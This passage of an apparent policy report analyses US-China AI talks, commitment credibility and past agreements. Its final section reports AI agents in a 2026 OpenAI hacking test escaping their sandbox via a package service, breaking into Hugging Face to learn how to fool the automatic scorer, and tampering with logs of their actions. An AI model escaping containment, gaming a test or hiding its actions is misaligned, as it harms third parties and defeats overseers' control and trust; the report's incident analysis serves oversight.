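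Something similar is possible with AI. Researchers at a Chinese safety institute might welcome an American demand for tests of dangerous capabilities, because they can't impose such tests on Chinese companies. But Bonn was a meeting of allies about economics, and Putnam thought foreign persuasion worked best between countries with close relations. In Beijing, support from Washington could easily discredit the people it was meant to help. Putnam also reports that the negotiators at Bonn usually misjudged each other's domestic politics, even though they came from open societies, and Chinese politics is much harder to read.

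### Who punishes a leader for breaking his word

A government that is able to keep a promise may still choose not to. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, explained how domestic politics could make a leader's word more credible. In his model, two governments confront each other in public, and either can attack, back down or escalate at any point. A leader who backs down suffers politically at home, and this "audience cost" rises as the confrontation goes on. Because that makes bluffing risky, a leader who keeps escalating probably means it. Fearon expected democracies to have stronger domestic audiences, and so to signal their intentions more clearly than authoritarian states.

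His model concerns threats. Everyone can see whether a threatened attack took place, but a government might break a promise on AI testing in secret. Even the prospect of severe punishment at home has little effect on a leader if the public never learns what he did. Suppose the government would gain 3 points by quietly letting a company skip a test, and its leader would lose 5 at home if people found out. With a 50% chance of discovery, the expected loss is 2.5, so the government gains by cheating. With an 80% chance, the expected loss is 4, which is more than the gain.

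Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, objected that most authoritarian leaders have audiences too, because they depend on generals, ministers or senior party members who can remove them. She argued that such a leader faces audience costs under three conditions. The people around him must be able and willing to act together against him, they must think that backing down is worse than never having made the threat, and foreigners must be able to see that he could lose his job.

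Officials find it hard to act together against a leader because anyone who moves alone is likely to end up in prison. In 1964 the plotters against the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev waited until the secret police had joined them. They succeeded partly because Khrushchev did not personally control the secret police, and nearly all the senior officials kept their jobs afterwards. Weeks compared kinds of government in past military disputes and found that democracies had no significant advantage over most authoritarian governments, including single-party states. The exceptions included regimes in which one man controls the security services himself and gives high office to people who would lose their positions if he lost power.

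China has long looked like a single-party state in this scheme, since the Party controls careers and has institutions older than any leader. Under Xi it has moved towards personal rule. The legislature abolished the presidential term limit in 2018, and the Standing Committee chosen in 2022 consists largely of his allies. He has also purged senior military officers, and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, has a seat on the Party's national security commission. It is hard to name a group that could remove Xi for breaking his word to Washington, and a foreigner would find it even harder to observe one. So the reply to Fearon is convincing about authoritarian states in general but probably applies less to China now than it did in 2008.

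Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, found another way Chinese leaders can limit their own ability to back down. Nationalist protests can turn against the government and become harder to stop as they grow. By allowing one, leaders therefore signal to foreigners that a concession would be dangerous for the leadership. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the authorities allowed angry crowds outside US diplomatic buildings. After a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided in 2001, they kept students from protesting in the streets. Weiss argues that these choices affected American officials' view of Beijing's resolve.

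This method can show toughness, or restraint when the government prevents a protest, but it is little use for proving that Beijing will keep an AI agreement. Crowds in China are unlikely to demand that the government honour a promise to test models, and the authorities would hardly let an independent movement form to demand it.

*Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) found that ordinary Chinese people disapproved when their government threatened force and did not follow through. But they supported vague bluster, and they accepted restraint more readily when the government presented it as a step towards future success. A government that controls the news can supply such an explanation whenever it needs one.

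The evidence for audience costs is weak even in democracies. Researchers who looked for them in crises since 1945 found hardly any clear cases. Leaders mostly avoided threats they could not back down from, and the public cared more about the policy than about the leader's consistency. Authoritarian governments also did not seem to understand democratic politics as the theory requires. So even if American voters would punish a president for breaking an AI agreement, Chinese officials might not count on it.

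The political damage leaders suffer at home for going back on their public statements could also work against an agreement. Trump has told his supporters that he opposes global regulation of AI, and Xi has told his supporters that China will be a leading AI power. Either would probably suffer more at home for appearing to hold his country back than for failing to keep a promise on AI testing.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

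On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to benefit its own companies. The pledge did not cover spying for national security. Obama had signed an order in April that allowed sanctions for commercial hacking, and by late August the press was reporting that his officials might use it against Chinese companies. Xi sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington two weeks before the summit, and the two sides settled most of the terms within days.

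The pledge gave neither government a right to inspect anything. Much of the public evidence about whether China kept it came from American security companies, which could see break-ins on their customers' networks. In June 2016 one of them, FireEye, published a review of 72 groups that it believed worked in China or for the Chinese state. FireEye had found 262 successful intrusions since early 2013, 182 of them against organisations in the United States. The number active each month fell from about 60 in early 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016.

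At first sight this looks like a great success for the pledge, but the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before it. At least four things could have contributed:

- The pledge itself, and the order to stop that Chinese agencies presumably received with it.
- American pressure before the pledge, including criminal charges against five Chinese military officers in May 2014 and the later threat of sanctions.
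- Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and his campaign against corruption, which made it harder for military hackers to sell their services on the side.
- Better hiding. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, and more skilful hackers would have left fewer of them.

FireEye attributed the decline partly to the military reforms and American pressure, and warned that the remaining groups had become more selective. Another security company, CrowdStrike, said in October 2015 that it had blocked attempts by hackers linked to China against American technology and drug companies, beginning the day after the pledge was announced. The evidence suggests that commercial hacking did fall, and that the pledge contributed to the decline but didn't start it.

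The pledge did not hold. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China's conduct was well outside what it had agreed to. The next month the US Justice Department charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign carried out in association with the Ministry of State Security. American officials said the campaign violated the pledge. China denied the accusation, as it had denied earlier ones.

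The US accusation is credible about the hacking because prosecutors named people, an employer and victims. But the pledge prohibited hacking for a particular purpose, and purpose is much harder to prove. Jet engine designs, for example, are useful to both an air force and an aircraft manufacturer. A promise on AI would have the same weakness if it depended on why a company trained a model, such as for defence rather than attack.

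The kind of defection is also unclear. Military hacking had fallen, while much of the later activity came from the Ministry of State Security and its contractors. Xi may have let the ministry carry on, or he may have ordered a halt that the ministry evaded. The second possibility would be good evidence that fragmentation matters in China, but outsiders can't tell which happened because they see only the intrusions, which look the same in both cases.

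At the same press conference in 2015, Xi said that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. Satellite photographs later showed hangars, radar and weapons on the artificial islands there. The Chinese government calls these facilities defensive, so it does not admit breaking its word, but the photographs confirm that they exist.

### Geneva and Lima

The first intergovernmental meeting on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Biden and Xi had agreed to it the previous November. A White House technology official and an acting State Department envoy led the American side, and the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side. The two sides issued separate accounts and no joint text. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions.

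No second meeting followed the one in Geneva. Asia Society says the channel did not survive the change of US administration, mainly because diplomats and White House generalists ran it, and neither had technical capacity or authority over frontier models. This plausibly explains the channel's weakness, since no agency had work at stake that gave it a reason to defend the talks. But there was no second round in Biden's remaining eight months as president either. In August 2024 Chinese officials still spoke of holding one at a suitable time. They had suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control in July over American weapons sales to Taiwan, so relations in general were getting in the way.

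Neither government broke a promise over the Geneva talks, because neither had made a specific one. Both let the channel lapse, and the new American administration did not revive it. China at least kept the same leader and foreign ministry, while the American envoy's post ceased to exist.

The Lima statement had more content. On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government reported this in its own account of the meeting. For the United States it repeated an existing policy, as the Pentagon had already promised in 2022 to keep a human involved in such decisions. For China it was a new public commitment. Asia Society, writing before Trump and Xi's later meetings, called it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. (The agreement that Bessent described in November 2026 would extend the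 idea to other military decisions.)

Neither government has publicly accused the other of breaking the Lima commitment, but neither can check whether the other is keeping it, because nuclear command systems are among both countries' most closely guarded secrets. The statement also leaves a lot open. For example, a president could order a launch because software had falsely detected incoming missiles, and this would still comply because a human had made the decision.

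The Lima agreement on human control of nuclear weapons was probably easy to reach because neither leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war, or to lose personal control of his own weapons. The promise is also easier to believe for this reason, since each government would want to keep it even if the other did not. Its credibility therefore depends little on inspection or on the political damage a leader would suffer for breaking it. The same would not be true of a promise to delay a profitable AI model.

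### Telephones that nobody answered

In April 2001, a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided, and the damaged American plane landed on the Chinese island of Hainan. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew China's military leaders, but he still spent hours trying to reach a senior official by telephone.

The two defence ministries agreed in 2008 to set up a direct line. In August 2022, Beijing cancelled several regular military meetings after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. On 4 February 2023, an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a secure call with the Chinese defence minister. The Chinese ministry refused, and later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a call. High-level military contacts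 resumed after Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

In 2001 Chinese officials probably had no authority to say anything until their leaders had agreed on a position, while in 2023 the refusal to answer looked more like a deliberate penalty. Faulty equipment was not the cause in either case. Some Chinese strategists also argue that safety channels make Americans too comfortable about operating close to China's coast. This kind of failure is the easiest to observe, because the American caller knew at once that nobody would talk to him. But it is hard to call a breach, because agreeing to install a line does not oblige anyone to answer it during a dispute.

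This is an awkward precedent for the incident channel agreed in 2026. A government that allows only one official position may say nothing until its top leader has decided what that position is. An AI-run cyberattack could do most of its damage during a wait as long as Prueher's.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other by cutting across one another's path and aiming guns, and their aircraft flew mock attacks. In May 1967, Soviet ships collided with the American destroyer *Walker* on two consecutive days.

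The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972. It required ships following each other to stay far enough apart to avoid a collision, but set no fixed distance. Crews could not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missiles at the other side's ships, and they had to announce their movements with standard signals. Both sides also had to warn sailors in advance of dangerous exercises. The navies exchanged information about incidents through their attachés, and their officers met every year to review complaints.

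The American and Soviet navies both sometimes broke the rules they had agreed on for ships and aircraft at sea, but dangerous encounters became less common. One often-repeated estimate puts them at more than 100 a year in the late 1960s and about 40 a year by the mid-1970s. Each navy decided what to count, so the size of the fall is uncertain. The agreement survived the 1973 Middle East war, when large American and Soviet fleets crowded into the Mediterranean, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. A dispute over the Soviet killing of an American officer in East Germany delayed the annual meeting in 1985, but the rules stayed in force.

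In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, inside waters that the Soviet Union claimed as its own. The agreement applied to the high seas, so it was unclear whether the bumping violated it. The two governments had never settled how freely warships could pass through territorial waters.

The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement lasted for several reasons. A captain could see when another ship came too close, so detecting a violation did not require access to secrets. Each navy could retaliate, and sailors on both sides wanted to avoid collisions. The same officers who had to obey the rules also handled complaints, so presidents did not have to manage the agreement constantly. Nixon concluded it without a Senate vote, yet it continued under every later president, and Russia kept it after the Soviet Union collapsed.

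Graylin and colleagues cite it as a model for AI because it shows that governments can agree on procedures while expecting to remain adversaries. But the United States and China have already tried something similar, agreeing to regular maritime safety talks in 1998 and to rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014. The Pentagon still counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade.

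Different interests probably explain the difference. The Soviet navy sailed all over the world and wanted safe passage as much as the American navy did. The Chinese armed forces mostly meet American forces close to China, where they want the Americans to leave, and a little danger encourages that. Rules for AI accidents would be more likely to work where both governments fear the same event, such as criminals using a stolen model, than where one government gains from the other's anxiety.

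### The unified-state claim against the record

The five cases differ most in what each side could see for itself.

| Case | What the other side could observe | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber pledge, 2015 | Detected intrusions, but not who had ordered them or why | Fewer intrusions, then an American accusation that China had broken the pledge |
| Geneva meeting, 2024 | Whether another meeting took place | Both let it lapse, and the next US administration did not revive it |
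| Lima statement, 2024 | Only the statement | No known breach |
| Military hotlines | Whether anyone took the call | Chinese officials did not answer, or refused |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Most breaches, directly | Both sides broke rules at times but kept the agreement |

China committed quickly in 2015, as we would expect if unity makes agreement faster, but Obama was just as quick because the pledge needed no vote in Congress. American division slows treaties and laws much more than presidential statements, and nearly everything the two countries have agreed on AI so far has been a statement by their leaders. Wang's contrast between Chinese unity and American division therefore matters less for the talks themselves than for what happens afterwards.

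China's political unity has not made its promises obviously more reliable either. Xi made the cyber pledge and was still in office when American officials accused China of breaking it. His long tenure removes the risk that a successor will abandon his promises, but a leader who stays can also change his mind. The fall in military hacking suggests that unity may have helped China carry out the pledge. The later intrusions suggest that some agencies did not comply, or that the leadership did not want them to.

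The difference between the two systems matters most when each government tries to check whether the other is keeping its promises. No Chinese newspaper or court told the public that the Ministry of State Security was hacking foreign companies, but *The New York Times* used documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden to report in 2014 that the NSA had broken into Huawei's servers. Snowden fled abroad and faces criminal charges, so American openness has limits. Still, a US company that skipped a test it had promised would have to worry about employees, reporters, courts and rivals. Chinese officials could learn a lot about American compliance by reading the news, while American officials would have to rely on intelligence, private researchers or technical verification.

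Beijing can see what the United States commits to but cannot be sure the commitment will last. In 2018 Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement with Iran, which Obama's government had helped negotiate three years earlier and Congress had never approved as a treaty. People Graylin met in Shanghai were willing to cooperate on AI but doubted that Washington would honour an agreement. He agrees that the United States lacks a domestic coalition that could sustain one. Asia Society adds that each new administration replaces many senior officials in US agencies, which can end a programme even when nobody decides to cancel it.

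The risk that a new president will drop an AI agreement depends a good deal on who carries it out. Diplomats and White House staff ran the Geneva channel, and the next administration did not revive it. The Incidents at Sea Agreement was carried out by two navies that had their own reasons to keep it. The Lima principle also has some support in American law, since Congress wrote a statement of policy on human control of nuclear weapons into a defence act in December 2024. Chinese negotiators may worry less about a new president's opinion of an AI agreement if a permanent agency, or the companies themselves, would lose something by dropping it.

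## The 2026 talks as they happened

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng run the AI talks through the trade channel, and each step so far has come during or just before a meeting between Trump and Xi. Neither country has yet assigned the talks to a permanent agency with a stake in keeping them going. The talks are the most direct evidence available of how the two systems bargain over AI, but the record covers only about seven months, and outsiders have seen little beyond what the two governments chose to publish.

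### From Beijing to New York

When Trump visited Beijing in May, trade and AI were both on the agenda. The visit led to a Board of Trade to negotiate tariff cuts, and the leaders adopted the phrase "constructive strategic stability" to describe the relationship they wanted. The Chinese government then confirmed that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI, their first since a single meeting in Geneva in 2024.

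The first session took place in New York on 20 September, four days before Xi was due at the White House. He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, for talks on the economy and trade. Despite its headline, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI only in its last sentence. Four days later, China's commerce ministry described the session as the two countries' first dialogue on AI, held within the eighth round of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The round also covered tariff cuts, the trade and investment boards, and an extension of the trade truce.

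*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent spent that weekend working mainly on the incident channel. Within a week, both governments had listed the channel among their results. So both systems can agree quickly on something specific, at least when the leaders want an announcement and neither has to give up much.

### What each government published in September

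Xi's remarks at the White House on 24 September were mostly general. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), he said the two AI powers should each play to their strengths and not guard against each other. He proposed continuing the dialogue, exchanging views on risks and benefits, and working together to stop people from misusing AI. He also wanted humans to keep control of the technology. Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking.

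Trump said publicly that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported. The headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasted Xi's call for safeguards with Trump's resistance to curbs.

Late on 25 September the White House released its terms in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). It announced a communication channel for SI incidents and a dialogue on "risks and benefits related to SI", with the next meeting by November. China's list of terms was nearly the same. Berkowitz noted that the terms didn't specify which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each government would have to tell the other.

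### The dispute over the name

According to the White House, both sides agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI. Beijing called the forum the China-U.S. AI Dialogue in its statement. Reuters reported that China said it valued Washington's use of "super intelligence", which falls short of adopting the term.

By November, Chinese officials were willing to quote Trump's term "super intelligence" but not to use it themselves. In Xinhua's September account, Trump speaks of *rengong zhineng*, the ordinary Chinese term for AI. In the November account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), he proposes more cooperation on farm goods, energy and *chaoji zhineng*, "super intelligence", while Xi still says AI. The English version of the November account omits Trump's sentence.

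The dispute is mostly harmless for now, because the White House uses SI as a synonym for AI, but it could matter more in a detailed agreement. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people at almost everything. If the two countries set up a channel for reporting SI incidents and used that definition, they might have nothing to report for years. Under the White House's usage, a faulty customer-service bot could count as an incident. The negotiators will need a definition whichever name they use.

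### Trump's change of position

On 10 November, at an anniversary dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations, Bessent set out the American aims for the next summit. He wanted an exchange of testing practices, a working alert channel, and shared practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called at the same dinner for cooperation and careful management of differences, according to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026). That report mentions no Chinese proposal on AI as specific as Bessent's.

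Trump's own statements that month were harder to follow. On 19 November, in Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, he again rejected global regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The same day he told NBC that he and Xi agreed it would be good to set at least minimal limits. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, *特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, 2026).

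On 20 November, back in Washington, Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails". He did not say what they would restrict, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls the announcement a new move for a president who had argued that regulation would help China win the AI race.

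These positions are a little less contradictory than they sound, because Trump objects to rules that many countries would write, and he described the guardrails as something for "the two of us". At the same press conference, he portrayed the United States and China as the only leading players and said, "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). If he believes that, he will presumably accept only limits that preserve the American lead.

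It is also unclear why Trump changed his position. Xi had asked for safeguards at two meetings in a row, and his persistence may have helped. But OpenAI's agents had caused serious incidents over the summer, technical outages in the United States had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director, and voters from both parties had turned against unlimited data-centre construction in the midterm elections. Any of these could have persuaded Trump even if Xi had not asked.

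### The military statement

Bessent made the most specific claim about the Shenzhen meeting. On 20 November he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he narrowed this, saying that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved, AsiaOne reported.

Under the narrow version, a general could order an air raid and let the drones choose their own targets, because a human launched the operation. The broad version would forbid this, since software would be making a military decision with no human taking part.

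The Chinese readout confirms neither version. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The longer Chinese text has the same sentence, and neither text mentions military decisions. Xi's words are compatible with a military agreement, but they are poor evidence of a new commitment because he had said much the same in Shanghai in July and at the White House in September, and nobody claimed on either occasion that there was such an agreement.

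The American side has not put the agreement in writing either. The US government had published no account of the talks when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared just after the summit. By 28 November, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

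A shortage of time does not fully explain this, because the leaders did issue a written text on a related subject that day, a declaration with Vladimir Putin that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Both governments had also each reported the 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Perhaps Xi said something in conversation that his officials did not regard as an agreement, or the Chinese army had not approved a text. Bessent may also have summarised a vague exchange generously. On the public evidence, it is an oral understanding that only one side has described.

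Both armed forces have some reason to prefer it that way. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its work earlier in the year after the company refused to allow uses including lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon might still accept a limit that it set for itself, but the Treasury does not command the armed forces, so Chinese officials could fairly ask whether the Pentagon has accepted Bessent's limit.

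### The two sets of texts compared

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | AI; the Chinese November text attributes "super intelligence" to Trump |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To discuss risks and benefits | To discuss risks and benefits, and to prevent misuse |
| Incident channel | In the September list | In the September list; absent from the Shenzhen readout |
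| Limits on AI | Trump announced "joint guardrails" after Shenzhen | "Communication and coordination" on safety risks |
| Human control | Bessent: humans involved in military decisions, or in major operations | Xi: AI always under human control, with no mention of military decisions |
| Form of the Shenzhen results | Interviews and a press conference | An official readout |

The texts differ least on the September measures, which officials had prepared beforehand, and most on the November claims, which came out of an hour-long meeting. The meeting also had to cover Iran, farm exports and Taiwan, and interpretation took up part of the hour.

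The talks give some support to Wang's prediction that Beijing would bring a more unified position than Washington. Xi's public position barely changed between July and November, while Trump went from resisting guardrails to announcing them. Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also disagreed openly about selling chips to China. But "human control" is an easy position to maintain because it commits nobody to a particular test or restriction. The specific proposals in the public record came from the American side. Chinese ministries might disagree sharply over any of them if they had to carry it out, but they have no occasion to show this in a general readout.

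### What has started and what has not

China counts one formal session of the AI Dialogue so far, held in New York. The White House promised another by November, and Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the work. The dialogue's two heads, He Lifeng and Bessent, both attended in Shenzhen. Xi also brought his chief of staff Cai Qi, Foreign Minister Wang Yi and Guangdong Party chief Huang Kunming, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat with Trump and Bessent.

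However, there is no public sign of a separate session where officials compared incidents or tests. Washington could say it met its deadline by counting the leaders' conversation. But if the dialogue is meant to give officials time for detailed work, the deadline seems to have passed without such a session.

The incident channel does not appear to be working yet either. Bessent still described it on 10 November as something the two governments were setting up, and by early December neither had announced which offices would run it or that anyone had used it. In October Paul Triolo told VOA what had to come first. Each government would need to require its own large AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when an incident is serious enough to pass on. They would also need technical staff for the job. (How such a channel should operate is a question for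 the design of an agreement.)

The experts VOA quoted had not expected much more by this point. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic aim was to start a conversation about how each country sees the risks. The outcome in Shenzhen did not exceed their expectations. Of Bessent's three aims, only the one about human judgment produced any public result, and Bessent is the only source for it.

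### People who can test and people who can decide

None of the people either government named as taking part in the New York or Shenzhen talks tests AI models for a living. The officials with power over the talks work on finance, trade and diplomacy. The delegations therefore show what Asia Society calls the "expertise-authority gap".

The best-placed American testers are at CAISI, which depends on the companies' consent and can only advise. CAISI is also politically weak. In April the White House removed its head, who had come from Anthropic, after four days. Anthropic was suing the government at the time. That may not have been the reason for the removal, but the episode is unlikely to have encouraged other industry experts to apply. The reported pause on CAISI's publications, which began in June, is a more direct problem for the talks because it prevents Chinese officials from learning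 about American testing practice through CAISI's reports. They may also wonder whether CAISI's results would survive a disagreement with the White House.

CAISI's place in the government is also awkward. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip restrictions, so the Chinese engineers it would ask to be candid might see it as part of the effort to hold them back. The Treasury leads the talks but does not supervise CAISI. The Office of the National Cyber Director, another source of expertise, has just changed leaders.

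China's testers have no known power to demand an unreleased model either, and the foreign ministry cannot order the CAC to act on the testers' findings. He Lifeng outranks the ministers, but he is responsible for economic policy.

Cai Qi is a partial exception. He attended both the Washington and Shenzhen meetings, and he chairs the Party commission whose office is the CAC. If Xi agreed to something that required new tests of Chinese models, Cai could pass the order to the regulator. He accompanies Xi to most important meetings, so his presence doesn't show that he discussed AI. But it suggests that Xi could close the gap on the Chinese side more easily than an organisation chart implies, if he wants to.

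If Bessent and He Lifeng agreed to exchange methods for testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, Bessent would need the intelligence agencies to release parts of a benchmark that a presidential order made classified. He Lifeng would need the CAC to care about a test outside its filing system, and a laboratory to describe how Chinese models perform on it. Either man could make the promise sincerely and then find that those who knew the methods were not allowed to share them, or that officials with the power to use them saw no reason to.

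### Chips, blacklists and copied models

Each government also wants things from the other that have little to do with safety. The most important for China is access to advanced chips, which its laboratories need to train and run models. Washington has used licences to control which chips they can buy. The best one available to them is Nvidia's H200, which Bessent calls second-tier. He says Chinese buyers have ordered few of them because China is trying to build its own chips, though he thinks it is probably many years behind.

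Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power in foreign data centres without owning the chips. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department also limited this. The new rules restrict remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's foreign ministry called them a classic case of economic coercion. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the day before Trump landed, according to HeadTopics' *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*, a Japanese repost of a CNN report.

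Lutnick, whose department issued the restrictions, had favoured selling American chips to China. The Treasury and the State Department helped draft the restrictions, according to NDTV, so Bessent was working on them while preparing to talk about cooperation. He has since played down his differences with Lutnick and said that everyone was following the president's instructions. The politics had also shifted abruptly after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a leading advocate of sales to China, resigned over a relationship with a woman whom US security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry has called the spying accusations groundless.

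Trump left room for a deal that either allowed or barred chip sales to China. He said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, but added that the Chinese would then make their own.

China has strong leverage of its own in minerals. It had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire later in November. Chipmakers or other high-technology industries use all three. China's rare-earth exports to the United States were still about 75% below their level before controls, according to an American think-tank's figures cited in the CNN report. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that Beijing should avoid reimposing the rare-earth controls because doing so would wreck the trade truce. She thinks Chinese leaders see Trump as their best hope of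 stopping further restrictions.

China also objects to US blacklists, mainly the Commerce Department's Entity List. American suppliers need a licence to sell controlled goods to a company on the list, and the department often refuses. Huawei has been on it since 2019 and Z.ai, under its old name Zhipu, since January 2025. In September 2025 the department extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, then suspended the extension after Trump and Xi reached a truce that autumn. The truce now runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Xi did not mention the blacklists in the published readouts, but he asked at both autumn meetings for a shorter "list of problems", and Chinese officials have long wanted Washington to take their companies off them.

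American companies want Chinese developers to stop copying their models through distillation, in which a developer sends huge numbers of questions to one model and trains another on the answers. Companies commonly distill their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid competitors to distill theirs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Copying can also affect safety, because the new model may learn the original's abilities without learning when to refuse.

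In theory the two sides could trade these demands, with Washington taking some companies off the Entity List and Beijing stopping the copying. But compliance would be harder for the American side to check. China could see the removals in an official notice on the day they took effect, while the American companies would have to keep watching for suspicious accounts and guess who was behind them, much as security firms did after the 2015 pledge on commercial hacking. Washington could also easily put a company back on the list, but nobody can remove copied abilities from a published model.

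Bringing chips into the safety talks might give China more to gain from an agreement, but it would also risk letting any new restriction halt the discussion of accidents. So far the two governments have kept the subjects apart. Beijing had cancelled military talks after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, but it did not cancel the summit over the November rules, and Xi still asked for coordination on AI safety three days later. Bessent likewise said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". One summit is limited evidence, though, and China hosted it and had its own reasons to want it to go well.

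### Before Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would come, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The two are also expected to hold a separate meeting there, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*, a Greek report based on the Associated Press. Tariff cuts and the future of the truce are the main unresolved issues, so AI will again have to compete with them for time.

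Soon afterwards, in January, Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress, having won the midterms. They may restrain Trump's tariffs, which would suit Beijing, but they have also called for tighter technology controls since the Nvidia affair. Han Lin, a China director at the consultancy The Asia Group, told CNN that his firm was advising American clients to bring any requests to Beijing early, because the G20 was the last chance before conditions changed. It may also be the last such chance for the AI negotiators. A Chinese statement that mentioned military decisions would mean that both governments had given Bessent's account, and a date and list of participants for the next session would show that the talks can be held without the two presidents.

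## How an agreement could be built to fit both systems

Washington and Beijing have agreed on a channel for AI incidents, and the US also expects to exchange testing methods. They could go further and accept each other's test results, or limit what developers may train and check that the limits hold. How well each arrangement would work depends on who has to act in each country, whether anyone can compel them, what the other government can see, and how the arrangement could fail.

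### The attack on Hugging Face

The incident channel is easiest to judge against a real accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of problems called ExploitGym to test how well several models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the sandbox had one indirect link to the internet, a service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, reached a machine with internet access, and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face.

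METR and Redwood Research later studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. They found that some 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and that 700 of them joined the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents wanted the test answers, but METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce answers and wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents also tampered with records of their actions.

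The damage was fairly small. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed related to such tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents also downloaded some of the company's source code.

The published accounts mostly give days, so the hours below are approximate. They count from the start of 11 July, when the attack was approaching its peak.

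| Hour | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 July | The most intense phase begins |
| 60 | 13 July | The activity ends |
| 120 | 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent of unknown origin broke in |
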